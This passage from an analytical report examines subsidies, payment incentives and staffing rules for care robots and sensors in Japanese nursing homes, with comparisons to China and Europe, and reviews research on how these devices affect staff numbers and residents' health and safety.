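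Companies must renew the registration every year, but the panel re-examines a product only if doubts arise. Re-examination therefore depends on someone noticing a problem and reporting it, and reporting near misses is voluntary. The association could use the yearly renewal to ask each company for its accident reports and the number of units still in use.

Homes may have little time to choose from the catalogue. According to Miyagi prefecture's Q&A for applicants, *介護ロボット・ICT補助金の執行・実績報告に関するQ&A*, the subsidy excluded anything a home ordered or received before the grant decision on 17 September 2025. The home had to install the device and pay for it in full by 9 January 2026. A home that paid even a day late lost the subsidy, even if its supplier had delivered late.

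That left about 16 weeks to sign a contract, take delivery, train staff and report. A careful manager would try out a borrowed device before applying. But a home that discovered in December that its residents disliked the device would have to choose between completing the purchase and giving up the money.

### What the add-on payments reward

Since 2024, care insurance has paid residential homes 10 extra units per resident per month if they use at least one of three technologies: monitoring devices, intercoms or care-record software. They must also have a safety committee, continuously work to improve their procedures and send data to the ministry every year. Homes that use all three technologies, share out tasks between carers and assistants, and show results can claim 100 units instead.

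At about ¥10 a unit, the 100-resident home in Chiba's second example would earn about ¥120,000 a year from the lower add-on and ¥1.2 million from the higher one. The home's own share of the cost of the sensors and network was ¥4 million. The lower add-on would take more than 30 years to cover that. The higher one would take more than three years, not counting the cost of the intercoms and software it also requires. The subsidy is therefore a much stronger reason to buy than the lower add-on, which mostly helps a home that already has a device.

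Uptake is consistent with this arithmetic. In the bills reviewed in May 2025, 21.81% of all eligible services claimed the lower payment and 2.48% claimed the higher one. Among homes with in-house care, most of them private, the figures for October 2025 were 30.64% and 8.45%, according to a ministry paper of July 2026.

The higher add-on has a consent rule that the Chinese pilot lacks. The home must put a monitoring device in every room, but it must first ask residents what they want, and it may switch the device off for anyone who objects and still receive the payment. Without this exception, a home would lose money each time it respected a refusal. The ministry explained these rules to the government's Regulatory Reform Council in December 2025 but did not say who should answer for a resident who can't express a view.

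For the yearly data, a home has to survey the well-being and functioning of only about five residents, however many live there, and must leave out anyone who doesn't agree to take part. Those five are probably among the more capable residents, because they have to understand the request. By contrast, the ministry collects data on working hours from every carer on the floors that use the devices.

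### How strong is the staffing gate?

The relaxed staffing ratio began with the care operator SOMPO Care. In December 2021 it proposed that homes with advanced technology be allowed to run with fewer staff than the law required, according to the secretariat of the Regulatory Reform Council. The cabinet included the idea in its reform plan of June 2022. SOMPO Care also runs one of the eight laboratories that help developers test devices for the ministry. The company stood to gain from the proposal, though it may still be a good one.

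Since 2024, a home with in-house care for 90 residents has been able to employ the equivalent of 27 full-time nurses and carers, instead of the 30 the law otherwise requires. Three full-time salaries are several times the roughly ¥1.1 million a year that the same home would receive from the higher add-on. The relaxed staffing rule is therefore potentially the largest financial reward in the system, and homes must pass the ministry's strictest check before using it.

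A home has to compare the results of its trial, which lasts at least three months, with the period before:

- Residents' scores for well-being and for everyday and cognitive functioning must not have fallen.
- Staff must work fewer hours in total and less overtime.
- Scores for staff stress must not have worsened.
- Direct care must take up a larger share of working time, according to a five-day record that staff may keep themselves.

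The home must also protect staff breaks, arrange for extra staff living nearby to come in during an emergency, check the equipment regularly with the manufacturer, train its staff, and keep visiting the rooms of residents who need it. After the staffing cut, it must repeat the checks at least once a year, this time with every resident and carer.

This is much more than China's ministries ask of a company before it goes from its first ten robots to 200. A home must pass every measure before it can cut staffing, and the yearly check is far better than the add-on's sample of five residents. But the gate has several weaknesses.

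The home takes the measurements itself, and no inspector visits and no outsider surveys it as part of the procedure, so the licensing authority has to judge from a standard form. None of the four measures covers falls or injuries, although a missed fall is the most obvious risk when a home has fewer staff and relies on sensors.

The comparison covers only residents who took both surveys, so it omits, for example, someone who broke a hip in the second month and moved to hospital. The home may also leave out a resident whose scores fell for reasons unrelated to the new way of working. This is reasonable in principle, since dementia gets worse whatever technology a home uses. However, the home itself decides which declines to exclude, and a frail population will have many.

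The home must also still meet the normal ratio during the trial. The ministry's draft rule, *第233回介護給付費分科会でのご意見を踏まえた審議報告記載事項の見直し案*, adds that a home may not go below the staffing level it reports as a result of the trial. But residents fill in their questionnaires with the usual number of staff around them, and up to a year can pass before the home has to survey them again with fewer staff.

The share of time that carers spend on direct care can rise while residents receive fewer hours of it in total. Suppose 30 carers work 40 hours a week each and spend half their time on direct care. Residents get 600 hours a week. If the number of carers falls to 27 and they spend 54% of their time on direct care, residents get about 583 hours. The share would have to reach 55.6% to keep the total the same. The ministry could fix this by asking for minutes of direct care per resident.

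At the end of November 2025, the lower staffing minimum applied to only nine homes, run by three operators, out of about 6,400 that provide this type of care. This is most likely because the average home already has one worker for every 2.6 residents, which is more staff than even the old minimum required. The rule's conditions may also deter other homes. In the ministry's 2024 trial of ten homes, four ended with more than three residents per worker. The highest figure was 3.14, still below the new limit of 3.33.

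The conditions for using the relaxation could soon matter more. In 2023 the ministry proposed that it could extend the relaxation to other types of home if national trials showed results, without waiting for the next revision of care fees. Trials are continuing in 2026. Large special nursing homes alone number about 8,500, and their residents are much frailer on average than those in the homes that can use the relaxation now.

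### A payment condition that worked in five months

Care managers plan services for people living at home, and every month they exchange plans and records with the providers who deliver those services. Many still do this by fax, post or hand. A national online system for sharing these documents opened in 2023. The ministry cites an estimate that the system would cut the time an office spends on this work from 52.4 to 18.1 hours a month. By May 2025, 5.3% of providers had joined.

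The government then made the system free to use. The share had risen to 9.3% by November and 10.2% by the end of December. In December the ministry announced a ¥192 billion programme to raise care workers' pay and improve their workplaces, and made joining the system a condition of support. The share reached 19.6% in February 2026, 35.8% in April and 45.1% in May.

Adoption rose by four percentage points in the six months after the system became free, and by about 35 points in the five months after it was linked to pay. Some of the later rise would probably have happened anyway, and providers may also have been preparing for the fee revision of June 2026. But monthly growth went from less than one point to about seven after the subsidy change, so the pay condition is the best explanation for most of the jump.

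There was a good argument for pushing providers to join in this case, because a provider gains nothing from the system unless the care manager at the other end has joined too. If offices joined independently, the chance that both sides of a given pair had joined would have been about 1% in December and 20% in May. Each provider was waiting for the others, and the payment condition gave them a reason to join at the same time.

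However, the ministry calculates the adoption rate from valid licences, so a provider that joined to get the money and still sends faxes counts as a user. From June 2026 the fee rules require evidence that providers have exchanged data. Paying providers to join before requiring this evidence did little harm because the system handles paperwork, and an office that dislikes it can go back to the fax machine. If payments depended on installing bedroom cameras in the same way, thousands of rooms could have them within a few months, before homes could run a three-month trial and discuss the results with residents and their families.

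### Who buys in China and Europe

In Japan's subsidy schemes, the care home chooses the device and receives the money. China's robot pilot leaves funding to the provinces, and Beijing rewards the supplier for the first use of a new robot. Public bodies sometimes buy equipment directly. Central government bonds, for example, paid for new equipment in public care homes, and a district of Hefei installed door sensors for older people living alone. A home that receives equipment this way may have had little say in choosing it.

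Some Chinese cities subsidise rental instead, and Japan has long done the same for people who live at home. Japanese care insurance spent about ¥393 billion on renting equipment such as beds and wheelchairs in the 2024 financial year, including users' own contributions, which is about 18 times the ¥22 billion budget of the subsidy scheme. When someone returns a rented walking frame that no longer suits her, the supplier loses the income, whereas a supplier that sells 20 mobility aids to a care home keeps the money whether or not anyone uses them.

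Europe has no common subsidy for buying care technology. Municipalities, insurers and families pay under different national rules, which the AAL Programme gives as one reason many small companies from its projects closed. Its study found that products sold only to older people usually levelled off at under 3,000 users. Every project that passed 10,000 users combined several sources of income, such as public contracts, insurers and family subscriptions.

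Projects that included a future buyer, such as a municipality or hospital, moved from pilot to contract twice as fast as others. This may be because better projects attracted such partners more easily. Still, the study found that many products were more elaborate than care providers needed, and a buyer who joins early can tell engineers when a product is too complicated for the night shift.

Public authorities in Europe can also use *pre-commercial procurement*, in which they pay several companies to develop competing solutions to the same problem and drop the weaker ones after each stage. Paying for development does not commit an authority to buying or deploying the winning product, and if it wants to buy, it normally holds a separate tender. An authority could make safety and older people's consent part of the test at each stage, but the method does not guarantee that it will.

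### When a device fails or sits in a cupboard

Suppose that the nursing home in Chiba's example stops using its 20 mobility aids after a year. The home and taxpayers have each lost ¥6 million, while the supplier keeps ¥12 million. The home also pays for repairs and subscriptions. In July 2025, a government panel recommended that the ministry support running costs as well as purchases.

If its product fails, a company in the Chinese pilot bears more of the loss than a supplier in Japan, because the ministries do not pay for the 200 units. This gives the company a stronger reason to build a robot that works, but also to keep quiet about one that doesn't.

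There seems to be no published audit in any of these places that counts how many subsidised devices are still in use. Japanese homes must submit an improvement plan and report on the effects for a set period, so prefectures have some information. Miyagi also asks for a staff survey and, for care software, several photographs of staff using it with the screen visible. These photographs show that somebody opened the software, but not whether anyone was still using it a year later.

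Shiga prefecture surveyed homes that had received robot subsidies between 2021 and 2023. Of the 116 that replied, about 83% felt that the robots had made their work more efficient, and about 98% wanted to introduce more. These results are encouraging, but the homes may have answered more positively because the prefecture decides on their next subsidy. Some homes also wanted more robots even though they had not noticed any gain in efficiency. They may have valued other benefits, such as less back pain, or expected the next device to be better.

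An audit would not be difficult. A prefecture could pick 100 subsidised devices at random two years after purchase, visit the homes and read the usage logs that most sensors keep. According to its 2025 review sheet, the ministry's promotion programme for care technology has no planned end date and has run since 2016, so there are many older devices to check.

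## What happened to care staff where robots were subsidised?

Japan's prefectures introduced robot subsidies at different times and on very different scales, so economists can compare nursing homes that could easily get a robot with similar homes that could not. Eggleston and colleagues did this for 857 homes in 2017 and found that robots led homes to employ more people. A later study of a subsidy lottery found weak evidence of the opposite. The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in a care home that tried out three robots and saw them add to the staff's work. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things.

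### A planned number of robots per home

The 2017 figures come from an annual survey that the Care Work Foundation sends to a random sample of care providers, about half of which reply. Of the 857 nursing homes, 26% had at least one robot. Monitoring devices were the most common, in 14.9% of homes, while 7.7% had transfer aids and 2.8% had a robot for conversation or company.

Homes with a robot had about 48 care workers on average, and homes without one had about 40. That gap alone is weak evidence that robots increased staffing, because homes with robots were also more likely to have a personnel manager and had more residents with severe needs. Managers who can't recruit also have a strong reason to buy robots, which may bias the comparison in the opposite direction. After the researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure, homes with robots had about 4% more care workers,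 a difference small enough to be due to chance.

To get round this problem, the researchers used an *instrumental variable*, something that affects whether a home gets a robot but has no other influence on how many people the home employs. Their variable was the number of robots each prefecture planned to subsidise that year, divided by its number of nursing homes. It ranged from zero to 1.16 robots per home, with an average of 0.21. Prefectures usually set the planned number in advance, then gave the money to homes in the order they applied. The subsidy typically paid half the price of each robot, up to ¥100,000 (about 1,000 US dollars at the time).

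The study first estimated how likely each home was to own a robot, given its prefecture's plan and its own characteristics. It then compared staffing between homes with high and low predicted likelihoods, instead of between homes that did and did not buy robots. This should keep a manager's private reasons for buying, such as trouble with recruitment, from distorting the result, because one home's problems barely affect the plan for a whole prefecture.

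The planned number is itself a deployment target, so the first step also shows that such targets worked when they were funded. A home in a prefecture that planned one robot for every two homes was about 21 percentage points more likely to have a robot than a similar home in a prefecture that planned none.

### More staff, on looser contracts

The table gives the estimated effect of having a robot. Regular employees have contracts without an end date and generally work full time. Non-regular employees have part-time or temporary contracts with fewer benefits.

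| | All employees | Regular | Non-regular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care workers | 28% more | No clear change | About twice as many |
| Nurses | 39% more | No clear change | 78% more |
| Everyone who works in the home | 26% more | No clear change | 76% more |

Managers of homes with robots were also about 26 percentage points less likely to consider staff retention a problem. However, turnover among care workers did not clearly fall. Robots had no clear effect on revenue either, perhaps because the homes were already nearly full.

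Effects this large are hard to believe. The average home had 42 care workers, about 12 of them non-regular, so doubling the non-regular group means hiring about a dozen people. It isn't obvious why ¥100,000 towards a bed sensor would lead a manager to do that, or how the home would pay them without extra revenue. The exact estimates are even larger, because the researchers worked in logarithms and read the coefficients as percentages, which is accurate only for small changes. Converted exactly, 28% becomes 32%, and the doubling of non-regular care workers becomes nearly a tripling.

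Part of the explanation may be that the survey counted people rather than hours. If two half-time carers replace a full-time carer, the home has one more employee but residents get the same amount of care. The estimate for regular care workers is a fall of about 8%, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of just over a quarter to a rise of about a sixth, which is wide enough to allow for this kind of replacement. Eggleston and colleagues acknowledge that total staffing, measured in full-time jobs, may not have changed, and they treat the number of staff hours per resident as an open question.

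Prefectures that subsidised robots may also have given other kinds of help. The money came from a fund that could pay for other improvements to care services, and a prefecture that worked hard to promote robots may have done the same for recruitment. The researchers allowed for whether each prefecture had subsidies to secure workers or improve facilities, and found that prefectures with and without robot subsidies faced similar problems of ageing and labour shortage. These checks make the method more credible, but with only 47 prefectures to compare, they could miss a real difference.

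Stanford University's news release about the study, *How robots are easing Japan's elder care worker shortage*, says the researchers could "confidently isolate" the effect of the technology. In the article itself, they write more cautiously that the method can "suggest" causal effects. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2025), by three of the four researchers, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, also links robots to higher employment and better retention, most strongly for non-regular care workers and monitoring devices, but it shows only a correlation.

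By 2019, 43 of the 47 prefectures had robot subsidies. Nobody had planned the rollout as an experiment, and within four years it had left few prefectures without subsidies to compare with the rest.

### The subsidy lottery

In 2021 one metropolitan prefecture in Japan used a lottery to decide which facilities could get its robot subsidy. *Impact of adopting care robots on labor outcomes in long-term care*, a 2026 preprint, linked the lottery results to the national database of care services and followed 200 residential facilities, 72 winners and 128 losers, from 2020 to 2023.

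A lottery solves the problem that Eggleston and colleagues had to work around. Because chance decided which homes won, well-run homes and homes badly short of staff should be spread fairly evenly between winners and losers. The two groups had similar staffing in 2020, before the draw.

In 2021 the winners lost an average of 1.11 care workers relative to the losers, with a 95% interval from 2.20 fewer to 0.01 fewer. The gap narrowed in 2022 and 2023. The share of part-time staff fell a little more among the winners and weekly working hours rose a little more, though both estimates were imprecise. The number of night staff stayed level among the winners and rose slightly among the losers.

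The researchers suggest that robots may have replaced some carers in the short term, but the evidence is thin. A fall of 1.11 care workers would be less than 3% of the 2017 average of 42 per home. The interval only just excludes zero, and the researchers tracked four staffing measures over three years, so one such result could easily arise by chance. The way the gap faded would also fit homes waiting until they were used to the robots before replacing carers who had left.

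The lottery decided which homes were eligible for a subsidy, and the researchers used eligibility as a stand-in for having a robot. Some winners may never have bought one, and some losers may have paid for one themselves. Both would make the groups more alike and understate the effect. If 80% of winners and 30% of losers had bought robots, the difference of 1.11 workers would come from only half the homes, and the effect on each of those homes would be about 2.2 workers.

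### Why the two studies disagree

| | Subsidy plans | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | 857 nursing homes across Japan | 200 residential facilities in one metropolitan prefecture |
| Period | 2017 | 2020 to 2023 |
| What the researchers compared | Homes more and less likely to own a robot because of the prefecture's plan | Homes that won and lost the right to a subsidy |
| Care workers | 28% more | 1.11 fewer in 2021, then a smaller gap |
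| Part-time or non-regular staff | Large rise in numbers | Share fell slightly more among winners |

Both results could be roughly true, because the circumstances were different. The robots of 2017 mostly did one task each, and most homes had none. The lottery took place during the pandemic, in an urban area where carers may have had more choice of other jobs. The devices may also have been different. According to the preprint, future studies need detailed information about the robots, because a home that buys lifting aids has less reason to cut night staff than one that buys bed sensors.

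Where the studies conflict, the lottery is better evidence about cause, because a random draw cannot be connected with a prefecture's recruitment policy. It is less informative about whether the result would hold in rural homes. Neither study shows that many people lost their jobs, and neither establishes whether residents got more or less of the staff's time. The 2017 homes may have had more people each working fewer hours, while the lottery winners may have had fewer people each working slightly more.

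### Three robots at one care home

Wright did 18 months of fieldwork in Japan between 2016 and 2020. He spent three months with engineers at the national institute that managed the government's project to develop care robots, then seven months in a care home that he calls Sakura. According to his 2019 article, the home had 37 care staff and 80 residents, whose average age was 89. Almost all the residents had some dementia or a serious physical disability.

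The home tried a lifting robot, a robot seal and a humanoid. In "Robots Aren't the Solution to Elder Care", an interview on the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, Wright described how each fared.

The lifting robot Hug is a heavy wheeled machine with an arm that raises a resident from a bed or chair. Staff at Sakura turned against it almost immediately, although they had good reason to use it. Marshall (2023), in *Review of Wright, James. Robots Won't Save Japan*, reports that 86% of them complained of back pain and that a resident who needed lifting had to be lifted eight times a day. But staff had to fetch Hug for every lift and put it away afterwards, because someone might trip over it in a corridor. Some residents found it uncomfortable and others didn't mind. In *Relatives and Robots*, a published conversation between the anthropologists Wright and Danely, Wright says that carers wanted to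 care with their own hands and that one compared using Hug to moving luggage.

Staff liked Paro, the robot seal, at first. It is warm, has fake fur, and responds to touch and its name. After a few days, one man in their care worked out how to unzip it, and one woman took it to bed and would not eat or sleep without it. The staff began to supervise its use and often put it out of reach.

The humanoid robot Pepper led exercise sessions from the front of the room. Residents at the back could not see or hear it well, and few residents followed its instructions unless a carer stood beside it and copied its movements. Staff had to explain to the residents every day what Pepper was. The robot also needed a wireless connection, and the home had very little coverage.

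All three robots eventually left Sakura. Wright concludes that they created more tasks for staff, raised costs and took some of the skill out of the job. A carer who had led the exercises, talking and joking with residents, copied a robot instead. When carers learned how much the robots cost, some asked why the money could not go into their pay.

This evidence comes from one home, and at least the Pepper was a trial model with limited functions. A longer trial might have gone better once staff had more practice. But Wright also interviewed managers and staff at several other homes that had bought robots, as well as people from robot companies, and found substantial evidence that people had largely stopped using the machines within a few months. In *Robotic devices and ICT in long-term care in Japan*, Vogt and König also found in 2019 that care homes were reluctant to introduce robots, although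 government agencies and business representatives agreed that technology was a suitable answer to the labour shortage.

Andrew Hundt, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, praised Wright's book but criticised it for showing residents mostly through the eyes of staff. Hundt (2024), in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, argues that Paro may have worked better than the staff or Wright thought. Some carers thought it was very good for the woman who grew attached to it, while others feared she was withdrawing from people. Nobody could tell from her behaviour alone whether she was lonely or had found something that calmed her. This uncertainty also affects the count of extra work, since staff supervised Paro partly because they had decided she was too attached to it.

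Hundt also responds to the likely objection from roboticists that early machines are always clumsy and that motors, batteries and software will improve. He accepts that new technology could solve some of the problems, but wants researchers to compare robots with ways of helping that need no robot. At Sakura, researchers could have compared robots with an ordinary sling hoist, since the staff were still lifting by hand.

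### Flexible work or insecure work?

The growth in non-regular jobs could fit Wright's 2019 prediction that robots would make care work more precarious, because a job moving and minding machines needs less skill and can pay less. It could also fit the account of Eggleston and colleagues, who describe the same kind of jobs as flexible work and point out that the Japan Nursing Association has encouraged part-time contracts to reduce stress. A nurse with young children may want three shifts a week, while another accepts them because nobody offers her five. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to ask the new part-timers whether they wanted more hours.

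Wright also expected robots to help homes employ migrant carers who speak little Japanese. In 2017, 20.8% of homes with robots employed foreign workers, compared with 14.3% of homes without. Eggleston and colleagues found no such difference when they used the subsidy plans to isolate the effect of robots, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction. Their data also predate 2019, when Japan opened a new visa route for care workers.

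### What the spread of sensors answers

Record software and monitoring devices became the most common technology in residential homes, which would probably not have surprised Sakura's staff. They already used tablets for their notes, and the home later bought robot vacuum cleaners because carers did not want to clean the floors. A sensor under a mattress stays in place and doesn't need a carer to introduce it every morning, so it avoids most of the handling that made Hug and Pepper a nuisance.

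The spread of sensors does not address Wright's findings about lifting, since transfer aids are still rare even though lifting is the task that hurts carers most. It also does not show that homes keep using the sensors, and ignored sensors are harder to notice than robots left in a cupboard.

Wright also argued that robots put distance between carers and residents, and sensors may do this more effectively than Hug did. In a government survey that Eggleston and colleagues cite, 32% of workers who had used monitoring devices said they visited residents' rooms less often. Sensors save time by reducing these visits, which helps residents who used to wake whenever someone opened the door but not those who looked forward to the visits.

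The Gulf Today newspaper column *AI is coming for our aging parents ready or not* (2026) points out that Wright's fieldwork largely predates recent advances in AI. This weakens his evidence on robots that talk, because a current language model could hold a much better conversation than Pepper. It matters less for his evidence on robots that were too big for the corridors. The column recommends using AI to relieve carers of administrative work, not to replace their time with residents.

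### How much time do the devices save?

The health ministry credits monitoring devices and record software with making care work more efficient. According to its official figures, the average saving was 17 minutes per night worker across 38 facilities, and about six minutes on records across nine facilities. The ministry aims to cut working time by 20% by 2040, which is 96 minutes of an eight-hour shift. The night saving is less than a fifth of that, and the record saving is about a sixteenth.

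These savings may still be welcome on a night when one carer looks after a whole floor, but an average of 17 minutes can hide large differences between homes. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare also published results from 152 facilities that trialled monitoring devices between the 2020 and 2024 financial years. Staff logged their own work for five days, and the ministry compared the time they spent on direct care and rounds before and after the devices arrived. This time did not fall in 30.3% of the facilities, fell by no more than 10% in another 27.6%, and fell by more than 30% in 17.1%.

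More devices did not reliably bring more savings. The ministry sorted facilities by how far they had increased the share of beds or residents covered by monitoring devices:

| Increase in coverage | Facilities | No time saved | More than 30% saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 points | 39 | 25.6% | 2.6% |
| Up to 20 points | 35 | 40.0% | 11.4% |
| Up to 30 points | 26 | 30.8% | 19.2% |
| 31 points or more | 30 | 43.3% | 16.7% |

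Facilities that installed the most sensors were more likely to save a lot of time, but also more likely to save none. The groups are small, so chance could explain some of this. Another possible explanation is that sensors save time only if a home changes its night routine, and some homes install them but keep doing the same rounds.

The measure is awkward because it adds time spent on direct care to time spent on rounds and treats a fall in the total as a gain. A home that cut its rounds by 20 minutes and used that time to help residents would be more productive by the ministry's own definition, but the table would show no time saved. Time spent checking the sensor's screen or fixing its connection would presumably fall outside both categories, so the figures may also leave out some of the extra work that Wright saw.

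The choice of facilities probably favours good results. In slides from April 2023, the health ministry said it ran its national trials to gather evidence for the next revision of care fees. One of the four strands took proposals from providers who were already keen to raise productivity. Such providers are likely to get more out of a new device than a manager who buys it to use up a subsidy before a deadline. The ministry also intended to use the results, for example to calculate how many more residents each night worker could look after if every bed had a sensor.

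### Managers and carers answer differently

The Shiga survey, in which about 83% of subsidised homes reported greater efficiency, has similar limits. Shiga prefecture ran it through its own online service for official forms between 18 March and 30 April 2024. The 83% combines homes that agreed strongly with homes that agreed "if anything".

The replies were not anonymous. One completed form that Shiga published gives the provider's official insurance number, its location in the city of Koka, and the month in 2021 when it bought its lifts. A disappointed manager would have had to say so to the office that paid for the equipment, in a public document.

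The form went to providers, so organisations answered it rather than individual carers, which may matter a good deal. In January 2020, Eggleston and colleagues surveyed more than 700 nursing-home managers, and 72.1% agreed that monitoring robots relieve workers' mental stress. In the government survey they cite, 42% of workers who had used monitoring robots said the devices reduced their psychological burden. Of the managers, 87.6% agreed that non-wearable lifting machines reduce physical strain, but carers with bad backs at Sakura refused to use one. According to Marshall's review of Wright's book, fewer than half of the care staff in homes with robots found them useful.

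The 72% and 42% figures come from different questions and different samples, so the gap between them is not a precise measure of how far managers overrate the devices. Managers may also see real benefits that a carer doesn't notice, such as fewer days of sick leave across the home. A prefecture could compare their views more reliably by sending the same short questionnaire to the manager and, anonymously, to every carer in each subsidised home, including a question about how often they used the device in the past week.

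## Did older people benefit or come to harm?

Japanese nursing homes that adopted more robots reported fewer bed sores and used fewer physical restraints. But homes that adopted robots to help residents move about reported more falls. In the largest trial of a robot seal for people with dementia, the seal did no more for residents' mood or agitation than the same seal with its electronics turned off. A review for the Japanese government found no tests of how several other kinds of device affected older people.

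### Bed sores, restraints and falls

Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston surveyed Japanese nursing homes about staffing and quality of care in early 2020 and again in 2022. In a summary for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, they report that restraint use and bed sores fell as homes adopted robots, especially monitoring robots. *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity revenue* (2024), a commentary by the think tank ITIF on an earlier version of the study, reports 26% fewer bed sores and 7% fewer falls at night.

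Bed sores develop when someone lies too long in one position, so they are a fair test of whether staff turn residents often enough. A sensor may free up time for staff to do this. The researchers also think lower staff turnover helps, because carers who stay get to know what each resident needs. The link with restraints is easier to explain, since a home may stop tying a resident into her chair to prevent falls if a sensor will warn staff when she gets up.

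The researchers surveyed homes twice, so they could compare each home with its own past. This accounts for lasting differences between homes, such as a richer owner or a better building, but not for anything else that changed between the surveys. The pandemic began in those two years, and a new manager might have both bought sensors and insisted that staff turn residents more often. The homes also reported their own figures. Lee and colleagues write that robots are "associated with" better quality, which is as much as this design can support, whereas ITIF wrote that care "improved immensely". In a home where four residents have bed sores, a fall of 26% means about one fewer resident with them.

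The extra falls involved mobility robots, which help residents with physical activity. The researchers suggest that vulnerable residents may get into difficulty when they use new technology to move about more. The robots may be badly designed, or residents who used to sit all day may be falling because they now walk. A woman who walks to the dining room every day and falls once a year may be better off than one who never leaves her chair. To find out, researchers would need to know how much residents walked, how often they fell and how badly they were hurt.

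Eggleston and colleagues, who compared homes in 2017, are more cautious. They write that robots may not harm the quality of care, and that more research would be valuable.

The evidence on lifting machines comes from smaller studies. *A rise-assisting robot extends life space and improves facial expressions* (2022) found that using Resyone, a bed that partly turns into a wheelchair, could extend the "life space" of residents with severe care needs, meaning how far they get from their beds in daily life. *Robotic Care Equipment Improves Communication between Care Recipient and Caregiver* (2024), a case study in one nursing home, used carers' eye movements to measure how long they communicated with a resident. The same team had earlier found that carers spoke to the resident more often, and both smiled more, after long use of transfer equipment.

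These results conflict with what Wright saw at Sakura, where one carer compared using the lifting robot Hug to moving luggage. The design of the machines may explain some of the difference, because Resyone is already under the resident when she needs to get up, while staff had to fetch Hug from another room. The case study also cites a report that about half of the facilities that had introduced robotic care equipment did not seem to be using it effectively.

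### What Japan has tested on residents

In February 2025 the Japan Research Institute, a consultancy, completed *ロボット介護機器の社会実装に向けたエビデンス基盤構築のための調査*, a review for Japan's medical research agency of the evidence on care technology. The consultants sorted devices into 18 categories and looked for tests of each expected benefit, including tests by manufacturers. The table shows their findings about older people for seven of the categories.

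| Type of device | Results for older people | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring in care homes | Well-being slightly better or unchanged | Measured two to three months after installation |
| Monitoring in private homes | No tests of the expected benefits | Some products tested only in care homes |
| Communication devices, including Paro | Less depression and stress, fewer difficult behaviours | Each study used its own scale; behaviour followed for one to two months |
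| Systems that combine data from several devices | Mixed | No way to separate the system from the devices connected to it |
| Software that predicts falls and similar risks | No tests | Few details of a company's accuracy test |
| Software that drafts care plans | No tests | Studies measured staff time and opinions |
| Training tools for staff | No tests | One survey of students who tried a virtual-reality simulation of dementia |

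Monitoring in care homes has the most evidence. The health ministry's trials covered 155 facilities between the 2020 and 2023 financial years, and residents' scores on the WHO-5 wellbeing questionnaire rose slightly. The consultants judged that the trials, at two or three months, were too short to show a clear effect on sleep or quality of life. A separate project by the national association of nursing homes put sensors and record software in eight homes. Its organisers reported better sleep and fewer accidents at night and in the early morning, but the consultants found no clear improvement in sleep, and the fall in accidents came from only some of the homes.

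Of the two, monitoring in private homes has less evidence, even though people there often live alone and have no night staff to notice a missed alarm. The consultants found a project in the town of Toin that looked for early signs of frailty in household electricity use. Its organisers reported that the health of 39% of participants improved over the year. That figure means little unless we know how many participants' health got worse, or how health changed in a similar unmonitored group.

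The review started from the hypothesis that evidence of benefits would interest buyers and so spread the technology. This affected what the consultants looked for, and all 17 possible effects they listed for monitoring devices in care homes are benefits, such as fewer falls, happier staff and higher occupancy. One is less time spent on night rounds, and the consultants cite fewer visits to residents' rooms as evidence of a lighter physical burden on staff. The list leaves out residents who miss those visits and staff who trust the sensor too much. The consultants counted safety as part of the evidence where a device needs it, but a review built around expected benefits can easily miss unexpected harms.

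### When the device is part of the accident

Japan's health ministry (厚生労働省) had asked about harm several years earlier. In late 2018 the audit firm Deloitte Tohmatsu surveyed care homes for the ministry, and 1,262 of those that replied had robots, mostly monitoring devices. Of these, 26.3% had had at least one accident or near miss connected with a robot. The 332 homes concerned could give more than one cause:

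- 36.4% reported a mistake by staff in operating the device.
- 29.5% reported a malfunction.
- 19.3% reported that someone had relied on the device too much.
- 13.3% reported problems with the wireless signal.

The survey question combined accidents and near misses, so the answers do not show how many residents were hurt. The homes were also not typical, because the sample included every kind of home that had received robots under an earlier subsidy programme. Only 36.7% of the homes surveyed replied.

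The same survey also has evidence that robots prevented accidents. The homes compared accidents and near misses of all kinds in the six months before they got robots and the six months after. Among the 737 homes that had only monitoring devices, about 40% reported fewer incidents per month, 23% no change and 9% more, while 28% did not answer. Since 76% of homes with monitoring devices had bought them partly to prevent accidents, some may have bought them after a few unusually bad months, and incidents would then have decreased anyway. Still, more than four times as many homes reported a decrease as an increase, so the devices probably prevented some accidents.

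These results are compatible, because a sensor can prevent ten falls and still contribute to an eleventh if the night carer waits for an alarm that never comes. A home that counts only total falls will see an improvement and may never investigate the eleventh. Only 21.3% of the homes with robots had formally tested the robots' effects, for example by timing staff or sending out questionnaires.

Recall notices and privacy complaints would reveal only some of the harm. Manufacturers recall products because of faults, so recalls would not cover the most common cause in the survey, which was staff mistakes. Residents and relatives can complain about a camera only if they know it is there. A low number of recalls or complaints would therefore be weak evidence that devices are safe, unless someone had also checked incidents in the homes that use them.

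### A robot seal and the same seal switched off

Companion robots have been tested much better than most sensors. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial of Paro with 415 residents with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. The trial randomly assigned each home to one of three groups. In nine homes, residents had individual 15-minute sessions with Paro three times a week for ten weeks. In ten homes, they had the same sessions with Paro's robotic functions turned off, which made it a soft toy. The other nine homes continued their usual care.

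In earlier studies, a person always encouraged the residents to play with the robot, so nobody could tell whether the robot or the company had helped. In this trial, an assistant introduced the robot seal with the same short script each time and then left. Other assistants, who did not know what the other homes had received, coded videos of the residents.

Residents looked at the working seal much more than at the switched-off one and talked to it a little more, but the two seals did not differ significantly in their effects on pleasure or agitation. Compared with usual care, the working seal brought slightly more pleasure and, in video recordings, slightly less agitation. A staff questionnaire on residents' agitation showed no difference between the three groups, although many staff did not complete it. Five weeks after the sessions ended, the benefits had almost entirely disappeared.

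The videos also showed that, in the first and fifth weeks, residents with the working seal showed more anger than those who received usual care. Some were angry because the session had interrupted them, some because other residents kept handling the seal, and some because the assistant took it away, but they were not angry with the seal itself. A small group probably accounted for most of the anger, but the researchers treat it as a possible adverse effect. They could report it only because they had decided in advance to measure anger and had filmed everyone.

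Moyle and colleagues concluded that a care home with little money can use a soft toy instead, and that Paro should not replace staff time. A trial that compared Paro only with usual care would have shown that it improved pleasure, and officials in governments that subsidise such robots could have cited that result as a reason to buy them.

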